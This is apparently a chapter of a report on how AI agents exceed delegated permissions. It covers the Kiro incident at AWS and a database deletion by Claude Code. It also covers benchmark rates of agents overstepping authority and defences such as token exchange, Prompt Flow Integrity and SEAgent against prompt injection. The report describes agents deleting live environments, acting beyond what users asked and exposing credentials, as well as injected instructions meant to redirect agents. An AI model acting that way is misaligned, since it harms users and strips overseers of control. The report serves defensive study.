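Alexey Grigorev seems to have reached a similar view after a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of his site, DataTalks.Club. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that he admitted relying too much on the agent, but that none of his preventive measures changed the agent. He added backups in more places, daily restore tests, and deletion protection. Such measures also help when an agent already has access without finding a stray token, as with Amazon's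 Kiro, which inherited an engineer's permissions.

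## An agent that inherited an engineer's permissions at Amazon

Amazon sells and uses the coding agent Kiro. When engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, ran it on a live system in mid-December 2025, it had an engineer's permissions. AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, stopped working in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported the interruption in February 2026, and Amazon disputed the report the next day.

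### Two accounts of the interruption

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's account, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers let Kiro make some changes, and that the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment in which the system ran. AWS treated such tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve a change like this, but the engineers involved did not need anyone's approval.

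Amazon blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. In AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job.

| Point | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What Kiro did | Deleted and recreated an environment | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Permissions | Kiro had its operator's, with no second approval | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
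| Extent | A system that customers use | One service in one of 39 regions |
| Other events | At least one more, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

The accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement does not address the alleged deletion. Amazon also does not say that a second person had approved the change, and it lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption, which is compatible with it lasting 13 hours because many customers check their spending reports only occasionally.

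Amazon's denial of a second event is less clear. In its published statement, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But it had also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and it told The Decoder that it added safeguards "following these events", in the plural. Perhaps something went wrong in an internal system that Amazon does not count as part of AWS. The evidence for the second event comes from unnamed employees, so outsiders can't settle the question.

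A similar dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) describes internal Amazon documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

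Neither account of the December interruption mentions lost or disclosed customer data. If Kiro did delete the environment, it harmed the integrity of AWS's own system and, for customers, the availability of the service.

### What the engineer could do and what the engineer delegated

Kiro already had its user's permissions, so $P_a \setminus P_u$ was empty. Running it with user credentials, which removed the excess permissions in the payroll officer's leave agent, would therefore have changed nothing.

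Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" points to a different excess. Let $I_u$ be the permissions that AWS intended the engineer to have, and $P_t$ those the task required. If the task needed nothing beyond the intended role, the excess over the task splits into two parts:

$$P_u \setminus P_t = (P_u \setminus I_u) \cup (I_u \setminus P_t).$$

The first part is AWS's configuration error, and correcting the role removes it. The second part remains even in a correctly configured role, because an engineer who looks after a live system may well need permission to delete parts of it on some days, and an agent that inherits the role has that permission every day. Amazon has not published the role, so nobody outside the company can tell which part contained the permission that Kiro used.

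$P_t$ is also less definite here than it was for the clinic's assistant, which had one record to look up. A faulty environment can often be repaired in several ways, and deleting and rebuilding it may have been one of them. A homeowner has the right to knock down a damp wall and rebuild it, but asking a builder to cure the damp does not delegate that right, even if rebuilding the wall would work.

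*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list but has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. Emily lost nothing important and was entitled to delete those emails herself, but she had asked only for suggestions. The paper takes its definition from the law of agency, under which an agent acts on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. It therefore counts this as a failure whether or not any harm follows.

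As in Baig and colleagues' tests with tenants, a permission check cannot enforce a limit that exists only in the user's words. AWS now lets administrators draw a cruder line. When an agent works through one of AWS's own MCP servers, the server marks each request, and a rule can refer to the mark. This one, from AWS's guidance, blocks deletions in the company's S3 file storage:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
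  "Action": ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteBucket"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  }
}
```

A developer with permission to delete files can still delete them by hand, but an agent using the same role through the server cannot. The rule distinguishes the developer from the agent but treats all the agent's tasks alike. It also has a large gap, which AWS acknowledges in separate guidance. Coding agents such as Kiro can run commands in a terminal, and a deletion sent from there carries no mark, so AWS applies the developer's full permissions.

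In December 2026, AWS previewed IAM (identity and access management) for Agents, which gives each agent its own identity. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". Kiro met that standard when Cost Explorer went down, because it had inherited an engineer's permissions. As with Copilot Studio's agent accounts, a separate identity helps only if its permissions are narrower.

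### The missing second approval

Requiring two people to approve a dangerous operation is an old safeguard. Saltzer and Schroeder call it "separation of privilege" and compare it to a lock that needs two keys. Each person can then hold broad permissions, because neither can use the most destructive ones alone.

Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action. This is a weaker safeguard, since the person who answers is the one who gave the agent the job. Amazon has not said whether the default was on in December, or whether the engineer approved the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was checking each step. If the engineer saw and approved a request to delete the environment, "user error" would be a much better description than it now appears.

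Developers often skip this kind of check when it is optional. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells code-checking software, so it has an interest in the result. Amazon's engineers also had a reason to hand work to Kiro. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely.

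A second approval is more important for an agent because the agent can go from a diagnosis to a command that deletes an environment in seconds, before anyone has read the diagnosis. A person's command would take effect just as quickly, but the person usually has to find the right command, read the name of the target and type it first, and may mention the plan to a colleague. Each step is a chance to notice a mistake. AWS also points out in its guidance that an agent can send thousands of requests in seconds. Requiring a second approval for the requests that need it gives someone time to check them before they run.

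Whether Amazon's new rule does this depends on what "peer review for production access" means. If a colleague has to approve each change, the rule would have given someone a chance to reject the deletion. If the colleague only approves the engineer's access to the live system, the agent could still use that approved access to delete the environment. Amazon didn't specify which in its statement.

### Whether any tool could have caused it

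Amazon says the same issue could have occurred "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is literally true, because the role allowed the deletion and AWS would have accepted it from a script or from the engineer directly. The role's permissions are also the part that AWS could fix with certainty, since a role without permission to delete would have blocked the agent, the script and the engineer alike.

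It is a much weaker argument that AI was incidental, because it shows only that other tools could have deleted the environment, not how likely they were to do so. A script deletes an environment if somebody wrote that instruction into it, and a colleague can read the script first. If the newspaper's sources are right, nobody had decided to delete the environment when the engineers started Kiro, and the agent came up with the deletion while working on something else.

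AWS tells its customers that developers' roles are broad because developers exercise judgment about what to delete and when, whereas an agent with the same role "operates at machine speed without human judgment". It advises customers to assume that an agent may use any permission it has. In one of its examples, an agent concludes that production data is unused and deletes it to save money. If this advice is sound, giving an agent an engineer's role is riskier than giving the same role to the engineer.

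Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. To support the claim, it would need to compare the percentage of agents' changes that were harmful with the percentage for people doing similar work. A count of incidents alone could mislead in either direction because agents' share of the work was growing.

"User error, not AI" also treats the two causes as alternatives, but by the newspaper's account the interruption required both. The deletion at PocketOS also required both.

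Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, later described an Amazon agent with more restricted access, which the team that runs Kiro's servers uses to investigate alarms. The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, and an engineer decides what to do about its findings. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls. This shows that a team can get useful work from an agent on a live system without giving it an engineer's full role. It doesn't prove that Amazon changed its mind about Kiro, because an agent that only investigates needs less access than one that makes repairs.

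### Measuring how often agents overstep

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, tried to measure how often agents go beyond what their users delegated, using a set of tests called AuthorizationBench. One interruption isn't enough to estimate that rate.

They started from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and developed them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including software, finance, healthcare and travel. For each task they wrote what they call an authorization contract,

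$$\mathcal{A} = (I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O}),$$

where $I$ is the user's instruction, $\mathcal{C}$ the criteria for completing the task, and $\mathcal{O}$ the specific actions that would exceed the user's authority. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. Posting on the forum from the user's account belongs to $\mathcal{O}$. One agent posted sensitive code there and then reported the correct fix, so it completed the task and exceeded its authority in the same run.

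The researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so every agent could do things its user had not authorized, much as Kiro could at Amazon. Every task could also be completed without those actions.

The study covered four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that runs a model's loop and tools). Across these 24 configurations, agents exceeded their authority in 1,315 of 6,864 runs, or 19.2%.

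| Model | Exceeded authority, all runs | Lowest and highest configuration | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 10.5% to 19.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 15.7% to 21.7% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 16.8% to 21.3% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 19.2% to 26.6% | 94.8% |

The harness, as well as the model, affected how often agents exceeded their authority. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 10.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 17.8% in Anthropic's. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high) because GPT-5.6 Sol improved while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse. Completing more tasks was not associated with fewer violations. GLM 5.3 completed nearly as many tasks as the two best models but exceeded its authority most often.

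In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under innocent pressure (23.5% of runs) than when the task contained a malicious instruction (17.6%). Innocent pressure included vague instructions and forbidden shortcuts with fewer steps than the permitted route. This fits the Kiro case, which had no attacker. In another 91 pairs, agents overstepped about as often when the forbidden action would do direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%), a difference that could be due to chance. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent will be much more careful because the system is live.

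The researchers claim too much when they say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. They built the tasks from known failures and pressured the agent in each, and 118 of the 286 contain a malicious instruction, so the rate in everyday work could be far lower. It could also be higher for long jobs, since these runs lasted about five minutes and the researchers counted only the violations listed in advance.

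They repeated 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of a violation, the share with at least one in three runs would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.192)^3 \approx 0.47.$$

The observed share was 24.3%. Unless those 30 tasks were unusually easy, an agent tends to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks but not on others. Developers will probably learn more by testing an agent on many tasks than by running one task many times.

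*SNARE* (2026), which covers only coding agents on harmless requests, found a very similar rate of 19.51%. The match is probably a coincidence because the two studies used such different tasks, but both found the behavior in widely used agents. In one *SNARE* task, a user asked the agent only to move a database to a new format, and all four agent and model pairs exposed live credentials.

### Stating the limits and asking first

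Zhang and colleagues did not test a remedy. They found that agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% when they didn't. This doesn't show that consulting the user reduced violations. In 68% of the runs with both a consultation and a violation, the agent didn't consult the user until after the first violation. The simulated user also refused every unauthorized proposal, however the agent phrased it, whereas a real engineer in the middle of a repair might approve one.

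Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, compared paired tasks with and without a statement of what Claude Code was authorized to do. The agent never overstepped when the prompt included the statement, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks when the researchers removed it. A sentence listing what an agent may change takes little effort to write, so it is probably worthwhile for an engineer about to run one on a live system. The researchers suspect that the agent was matching its actions to the wording instead of working out the limits of the job. If so, the sentence may not help with an action the engineer failed to foresee.

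Products that ask before continuing may also take fewer unrequested actions, but reports differ on how many fewer. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review that covers the same experiment, reports substantially fewer with OpenHands, which asks, than with more permissive products. Zhang and colleagues found hardly any such advantage in their tests, where OpenHands averaged 18.1% and the other two harnesses averaged 19.6% and 19.7%.

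## Which permission checks would have prevented these failures

The right check depends on whose permissions the software was using and what led to the harmful call. For example, asking the user to approve each step would not have protected the patients in the medical assistant's database, because the user was the one seeking someone else's record. In the table, Tenable's travel agent is the example for Copilot Studio.

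| Case | Whose identity acted | Excess permissions | Choice that created them | What used them | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assistant | The application's | Reading other patients' records | The tool ignored the session | Ordinary request, injected text | Confidentiality |
| Job-site chatbot | A database administrator's | Reading, changing and deleting everything | One connection with full rights | Ordinary request, injected text | Both |
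| Travel agent | Credentials stored in the agent | Other customers' bookings, and the price field | Actions that reached every booking and field | Ordinary request | Both |
| Document assistant | The search service's | Other customers' documents | No filter on the search | Ordinary question, injected text | Confidentiality |
| Lilli | The platform's database account | By CodeWall's account, reading and writing the whole database | No sign-in at some addresses, and one broad account | Direct intrusion | Confidentiality, with integrity at risk |
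| PocketOS | The founder's, through a token | Everything except managing domains | An all-purpose token in a file the agent could read | Model error | Integrity |
| Kiro at Amazon | An engineer's | Deleting a live environment | The agent inherited the engineer's role | Model error, by the newspaper's account | Integrity |

In the first five cases, the software had permissions that the requester lacked, so checking the requester's permissions would have blocked the request. At PocketOS and Amazon, the user was probably entitled to do what the agent did, so only a narrower limit on the agent or the task could have stopped it. The same applies to the Supabase support ticket, because the developer could read and write everything involved.

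None of the seven failures needed injected text. Plain requests were enough in the first four, CodeWall's agent broke into Lilli directly, and the last two involved no attacker. The Supabase demonstration, by contrast, depended entirely on instructions hidden in a ticket. Much recent research on agent permissions nevertheless assumes an attacker who injects instructions.

The false sales report and the overshared closure plan are not in the table because the permissions allowed everything that happened in both cases. Researchers set up four of the seven systems to test them, so the table doesn't show how common each pattern is.

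### A token that names both the user and the agent

A service can check the user's permissions only if it knows who the user is. Many services support OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The application receives a token and presents it with each request. The token lists scopes, which are broad permissions such as reading mail.

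*AI Identity* (2026) describes two poor ways to use OAuth with agents. The agent can reuse the user's own token, in which case the service can't distinguish the agent from the person. Or it can use a broad, fixed key, in which case the service doesn't know whom the agent is working for. Token exchange avoids both problems. Suppose employee 212 asks the payroll officer's leave agent how much leave their manager has left:

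1. Employee 212 signs in, and the agent's software receives a token that names the employee.
2. The model requests the manager's record. The software sends the employee's token to the company's authorization server, together with the agent's own credential.
3. The server checks both and issues a new token that names the employee and the agent separately.
4. The software presents the new token to the personnel system and asks for the record.
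5. The personnel system looks up what employee 212 may read, refuses the request and logs both names.

The main contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "sub": "employee-212",
  "act": { "sub": "leave-agent" },
  "aud": "personnel-system",
  "scope": "leave.read"
}
```

The first line names the subject, the person the agent is working for. The second names the actor, which is the agent, and the third names the service that should accept the token. This information doesn't have to pass through the model, so a hostile document can't cause the model to change the employee's number.

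If the leave agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the software can repeat the exchange. The new token then contains one actor inside another, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that this records the whole chain. However, recording the chain doesn't narrow access, because nothing in the exchange determines that the second agent needs less than the first.

The protection also depends on the personnel system checking the user's own permissions in step 5. Scopes limit what an application may do for a user, but, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out, they don't define what the user may do. The scope "leave.read" lets the agent read leave records without specifying whose. A personnel system that checks only the scope would return the manager's record in response to a valid token, the same failure as in the medical assistant.

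A limit on an agent's permissions can also be lost when a system issues a token. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a token with a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly validates the token and would deliver the summary to Bob as well. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can carry details such as the recipient. Surapani and colleagues consider the token format the easier part and say the unsolved problem is turning a request in ordinary language into limits that a service can enforce.

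### The intersection of three sets of permissions

A service that knows both names can require an action to be within the user's permissions, the agent's own permissions and the needs of the task:

$$P_{\text{allowed}} = P_u \cap P_a \cap P_t$$

Suppose the leave agent may read all 500 personnel records but may not change any. The payroll officer may read and update all of them, and employee 212 may read only their own record. As before, the table counts one permission for each operation on each record.

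| Request | User holds | Agent holds | Task requires | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 212 reads their own leave | 1 | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Employee 212 reads their manager's leave | 1 | 500 | 1 | 0 |
| The officer reads employee 212's leave | 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| The officer corrects employee 212's leave | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, the agent can show the officer the record but can't change it, so the officer has to make the correction in the personnel system. In the third row, the limit on the task protects the other 499 records. Without that limit, hostile text could direct the agent to any record in the company while the officer was using the agent.

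An administrator can write down $P_u$ and $P_a$ in advance, but $P_t$ depends on the agent's plan for the job. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for preparing the same report. The agent can process approved records locally, or it can fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, even though the report doesn't require that plan. If Amazon had granted everything Kiro's plan needed, it would have granted permission to delete the environment.

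Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look first for a plan that fits the permissions it already has. If $A(\pi)$ is what plan $\pi$ requires and $G$ is what the agent has been given, the agent looks for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

$$A(\pi) \subseteq G.$$

It requests more permissions only if it finds no way to do the task without them. Kiro would have had to look for a repair that left the environment in place before anyone considered deleting it.

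A program can also estimate which tools a task needs. The system in *PRISM* (2026) reads a task's description, assigns it to a role and gives the agent only that role's tools. This reduced the damage a hijacked agent could do to 15.9% of what full access would allow. The agent completed 78.2% of tasks, so an office using such a system would need a quick way for people to request a missing tool.

Even a perfect $P_t$ has a weakness if the service checks each call separately. Suppose a user authorizes the purchase of one item, and the agent hands the job to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. Both helpers stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which a helper must reserve the purchase before making it. *Bounded Agents* describes a more worrying case, in which a token that permits reading documents and sending email also lets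 an agent combine the two to send a confidential file to an outsider.

### Acting as the user or under the agent's own identity

Having an agent act with the user's permissions works best when people have different access to the same data and the service already records each person's access. For the leave agent, the personnel system records what each of 500 people may read. When somebody changes jobs, the agent's access changes with theirs, and nobody has to copy the rules into the agent or update them there.

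Giving an agent its own identity makes sense when the agent works with no user present or needs much less access than the people who run it. The company can then restrict or suspend the agent without affecting anyone's account.

An agent can act as its user or through its own account, and each choice lacks limits that the other provides. Kiro acted as its user and needed narrower limits of its own, while the medical assistant had its own account and needed each patient's limits. Token exchange lets a company use both identities, so the service can apply the user's limits and the agent's to the same request. OWASP made a similar recommendation in 2025, that each action run in the context of the specific user with the minimum privileges necessary.

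An agent's permissions can also grow without anyone deciding they should. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that a company approves to read calendars and that later gains tools for email, files or payments. They want a new approval whenever the tools change. They would also separate the identity that proves which program is running from the authority to act, and issue that authority only after checking each call. If Railway had issued Crane's token that way, for one change to one domain, the agent would probably have found nothing useful in the file.

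### Prompt Flow Integrity

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) proposes a design for attacks like the one on the Supabase assistant. It splits an agent into two. The trusted agent plans the work and holds a token with the user's full permissions, but it reads untrusted text only if the user approves. The untrusted agent reads that text and by default has no access to tools.

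Suppose a user asks for the date of a conference to be found and emailed to a friend. The trusted agent searches the web, but before it sees the result, ordinary code replaces the text with a label such as #DATA1. The trusted agent asks the untrusted one to extract the date from #DATA1, gets back a second label, and puts that label into the call to the email tool. The code substitutes the real date only when it runs the call. If the web page contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the only model that reads it cannot delete anything.

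The page could still supply a phishing link instead of a date. The system therefore alerts the user before outside data enters a privileged tool call or the final answer. It also alerts the user before the trusted agent follows instructions from an outside document, as it must when asked to install a program by following a web guide.

Kim and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo and AgentBench tasks with four models, all since superseded. The AgentDojo tasks cover messaging, banking, travel and office work, and the AgentBench tasks involve managing files on a computer. The table gives attack rates as ranges across the four models.

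| Measure | AgentDojo, ordinary agent | AgentDojo, split agent | AgentBench, ordinary agent | AgentBench, split agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which an attack succeeded | 39% to 81% | 0% | 95% to 100% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, main comparison | 81% | 62% | 89% | 68% |
| Average time per task | 5.5 seconds | 8.9 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 9.9 seconds |

A loss of about 20 percentage points would be hard for an office to accept. The researchers examined 108 tasks that only the ordinary agent completed, and in 76% of them the model had mishandled the labels or its requests to the untrusted agent. Newer models might make fewer such mistakes.

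Kim and colleagues counted an attack as a failure whenever the system alerted the user, because the user might refuse. The zeros therefore mean that no hostile data got through without a warning, but they don't show what would happen if the user clicked "yes".

The split agent would probably have stopped the Supabase attack, because the planning model would never have read the customer's instructions. But the developer would have seen an alert just for listing the tickets, unless someone had marked ticket text as trusted. Marking it as trusted would have made the attack possible again. The design does little to protect the medical assistant, because it assumes the user is the victim, and here the user, John Doe, is the attacker. His plain request would have gone straight to the trusted agent. His doctored web page might have caused an alert, but it would have gone to him.

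### A mandatory access control framework

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that programs cannot override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) applies this to agents in a framework called SEAgent. An administrator labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. Further labels show whether the tool's results are private and whether they come from a trusted source.

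While the agent works, SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has moved between tools, databases and agents. It compares the graph with the rules before each call. One of the rules, simplified:

```
if   tool A returned unverified content from outside
and  that content reached the agent now calling tool B
and  tool B writes or executes
and  tool B's sensitivity is moderate or high
then refuse the call
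```

SEAgent doesn't have to recognize an attack, because the content of the outside text doesn't affect its permission check. The graph also tracks messages between agents. In one demonstration, a malicious web-browsing agent with no access to the front door asked the agent that controlled the lock to open the door. SEAgent would block that call because the request came from an unverified agent.

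On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Attacks that planted hostile text in a document store succeeded between 50% and 80% of the time without SEAgent, depending on the type of harm, and never with it. A policy check took less than a hundredth of a second.

SEAgent's effect on ordinary work was uneven. On one version of a test called API-Bank, it made correct tool calls slightly more often than the unprotected agent for tasks with one tool or at least three, but less often for tasks with two (71.3% against 79.3%). In another version, which used SEAgent's memory component, average correctness was 68.3% with SEAgent and 73.0% without protection. Ji and colleagues call this difference modest, but correctness on tasks with two tools fell much more, from 74.4% to 50.0%.

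SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or register an appointment. The researchers suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove these false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let an attacker's edit influence someone's health record.

Labels that apply to a whole tool don't suit databases well. Supabase's server has one tool that runs any SQL, so the same label covers both harmless and destructive queries. If an administrator labels that tool as sensitive and able to write, SEAgent may block every query after the assistant has read a ticket. The rules can also match patterns in a tool's inputs, but a pattern meant to recognize safe SQL has the same problem as a filter that accepts only queries beginning with SELECT.

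Ji and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its permissions only when hostile input prompts it to. This assumption excludes PocketOS, Kiro and the non-hostile pressure in AuthorizationBench. An administrator could write a rule that requires a person's approval before any deletion, but none of the four published rules does this or compares a patient number with the session. SEAgent allows any call that no rule covers.

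### Newer designs and the cost in usefulness

Later systems have kept most of the protection with a much smaller loss of performance. On AgentDojo, *ToolFence*, which checks where sensitive values in each call come from, reduced successful attacks on the model Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by 2.0 percentage points.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) has the broadest results. Its system checks every tool call immediately before it runs. On eight benchmarks and three families of models, the system had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. Its performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most three percentage points. It supersedes the 2025 design in usefulness, although the two groups used different models and mostly different tests. A program that adapted its attacks failed against all 30 targets, which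 is encouraging but compatible with a true attack success rate of nearly 10%.

These benchmarks, too, test resistance to poisoned text. Zhou and Zhang argue that researchers should examine which unauthorized effects remain possible, as well as what the agents did during the test. An agent with PocketOS's token could pass all of them and still be able to delete every volume.

### Matching the checks to the cases

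| Case | Check the user's permissions | Narrow the agent's own permissions | Track outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assistant | Yes | No, since it serves every patient | No |
| Job-site chatbot | Yes | Changes and deletions only | Hostile job postings only |
| Travel agent | Yes, if the check covers fields | The price only | No |
| Document assistant | Yes | No, since it serves every customer | No |
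| Supabase assistant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lilli | Yes, since the intruder had not signed in | The instructions, but not all the data | No |
| PocketOS | No | Yes, if the agent could find no broader token | No |
| Kiro at Amazon | No | Yes | No |

The first two checks together cover every failure in the table, and both are old ideas that developers can apply with existing products. Tracking outside text isn't essential for these failures, but it becomes important when the task itself requires dangerous permissions. An assistant that answers email has to read and send it, so narrowing its permissions can't prevent the forwarding attack in OWASP's mailbox example.

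Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize disagrees with this emphasis on limits. He told ReversingLabs that restricting agents leaves them less able to find and close their own security gaps, and that nobody can approve in advance behavior that an agent generates as it runs. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. But a permission check only has to evaluate each request as it comes in, so it doesn't need to predict the agent's behavior. Faster detection is useful, but adapting after a leak can't make a patient's record private again.

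### When a person's approval helps

Human approval helps most with single, plainly destructive requests like those at PocketOS and Amazon. *AI Identity* describes CIBA, a way to obtain that approval through a channel the agent doesn't control. The agent asks the company's identity provider for permission, the provider sends a prompt to the user's registered device, and the agent receives a token only if the user accepts.

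User approval works badly as a general defense because people see too many requests. In the AgentDojo tests, an agent that asked before every tool call produced 4.11 alerts per task. Prompt Flow Integrity reduced that to 1.49. Someone who delegates 20 such tasks a day would still see about 30 alerts, down from 82. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may lack the expertise to judge an alert or may approve it blindly for convenience.

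Both research designs let users silence repeated alerts, which is understandable but risky. If a SEAgent user chooses to always allow a pattern, the framework creates a permanent exception that takes priority over the administrator's rules, so one hurried click can weaken a control that was supposed to be mandatory.

Zhou and Zhang suggest asking for approval less often and explaining each request more fully. One approval could cover several related calls while its conditions still hold, and the prompt would show what extra access the agent is requesting and whether a less intrusive plan exists. The approver should also have no stake in the decision, so a patient who asks for a neighbor's record should not be the one who approves the request.

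### What OWASP's incident data can show

OWASP's 2026 list, the most prominent evidence on how often these problems occur, moved excessive agency from sixth place to third. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment alone. For this one, according to ReversingLabs, OWASP collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Its classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them (86%) by type. Invicti, which quotes the OWASP document, gives the same counts. Votes make up three quarters of the final ranking and incidents one quarter.

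If $V$ is a risk's score in the vote and $I$ its score in the incident record, those weights give

$$S = 0.75V + 0.25I.$$

As a hypothetical example, if a risk scored 9 out of 10 with practitioners and 1 on the incident record, its final score would still be 7. Prompt injection has a real gap of this kind. It remains first, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident record alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

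Practitioners' votes and the incident record agree on excessive agency. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity says they agree most clearly on this risk, while Invicti reports full agreement only on the second-ranked risk, disclosure of sensitive information. The agreement is some support for the new ranking, but practitioners read about the same incidents before they vote, so the two sources aren't independent.

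Neither the ranking nor the counts give a rate, which would be

$$\frac{\text{harmful incidents}}{\text{tasks that agents carried out}}.$$

OWASP has a partial count of incidents and no count of the tasks agents perform. If companies use twice as many agents and report twice as many incidents, the record looks worse even though each task is as safe as before. Some kinds of incidents are also more likely to be reported than others. Customers notice when a booking system disappears, but a colleague who reads a manager's salary through a badly shared agent may never tell anyone. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products, so one company's careless sharing settings would probably not appear in them.

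The categories also overlap. The medical assistant's leak could reasonably count as excessive agency, prompt injection or disclosure of sensitive information. Excessive agency also includes unnecessary tools and missing approvals, which the published totals don't separate from excess permissions.

If a check outside the model logs every tool call, a company can divide refused calls by all calls to estimate how often its own agents request something they aren't permitted to have. The figure would still miss calls like Kiro's, which the permissions allowed.
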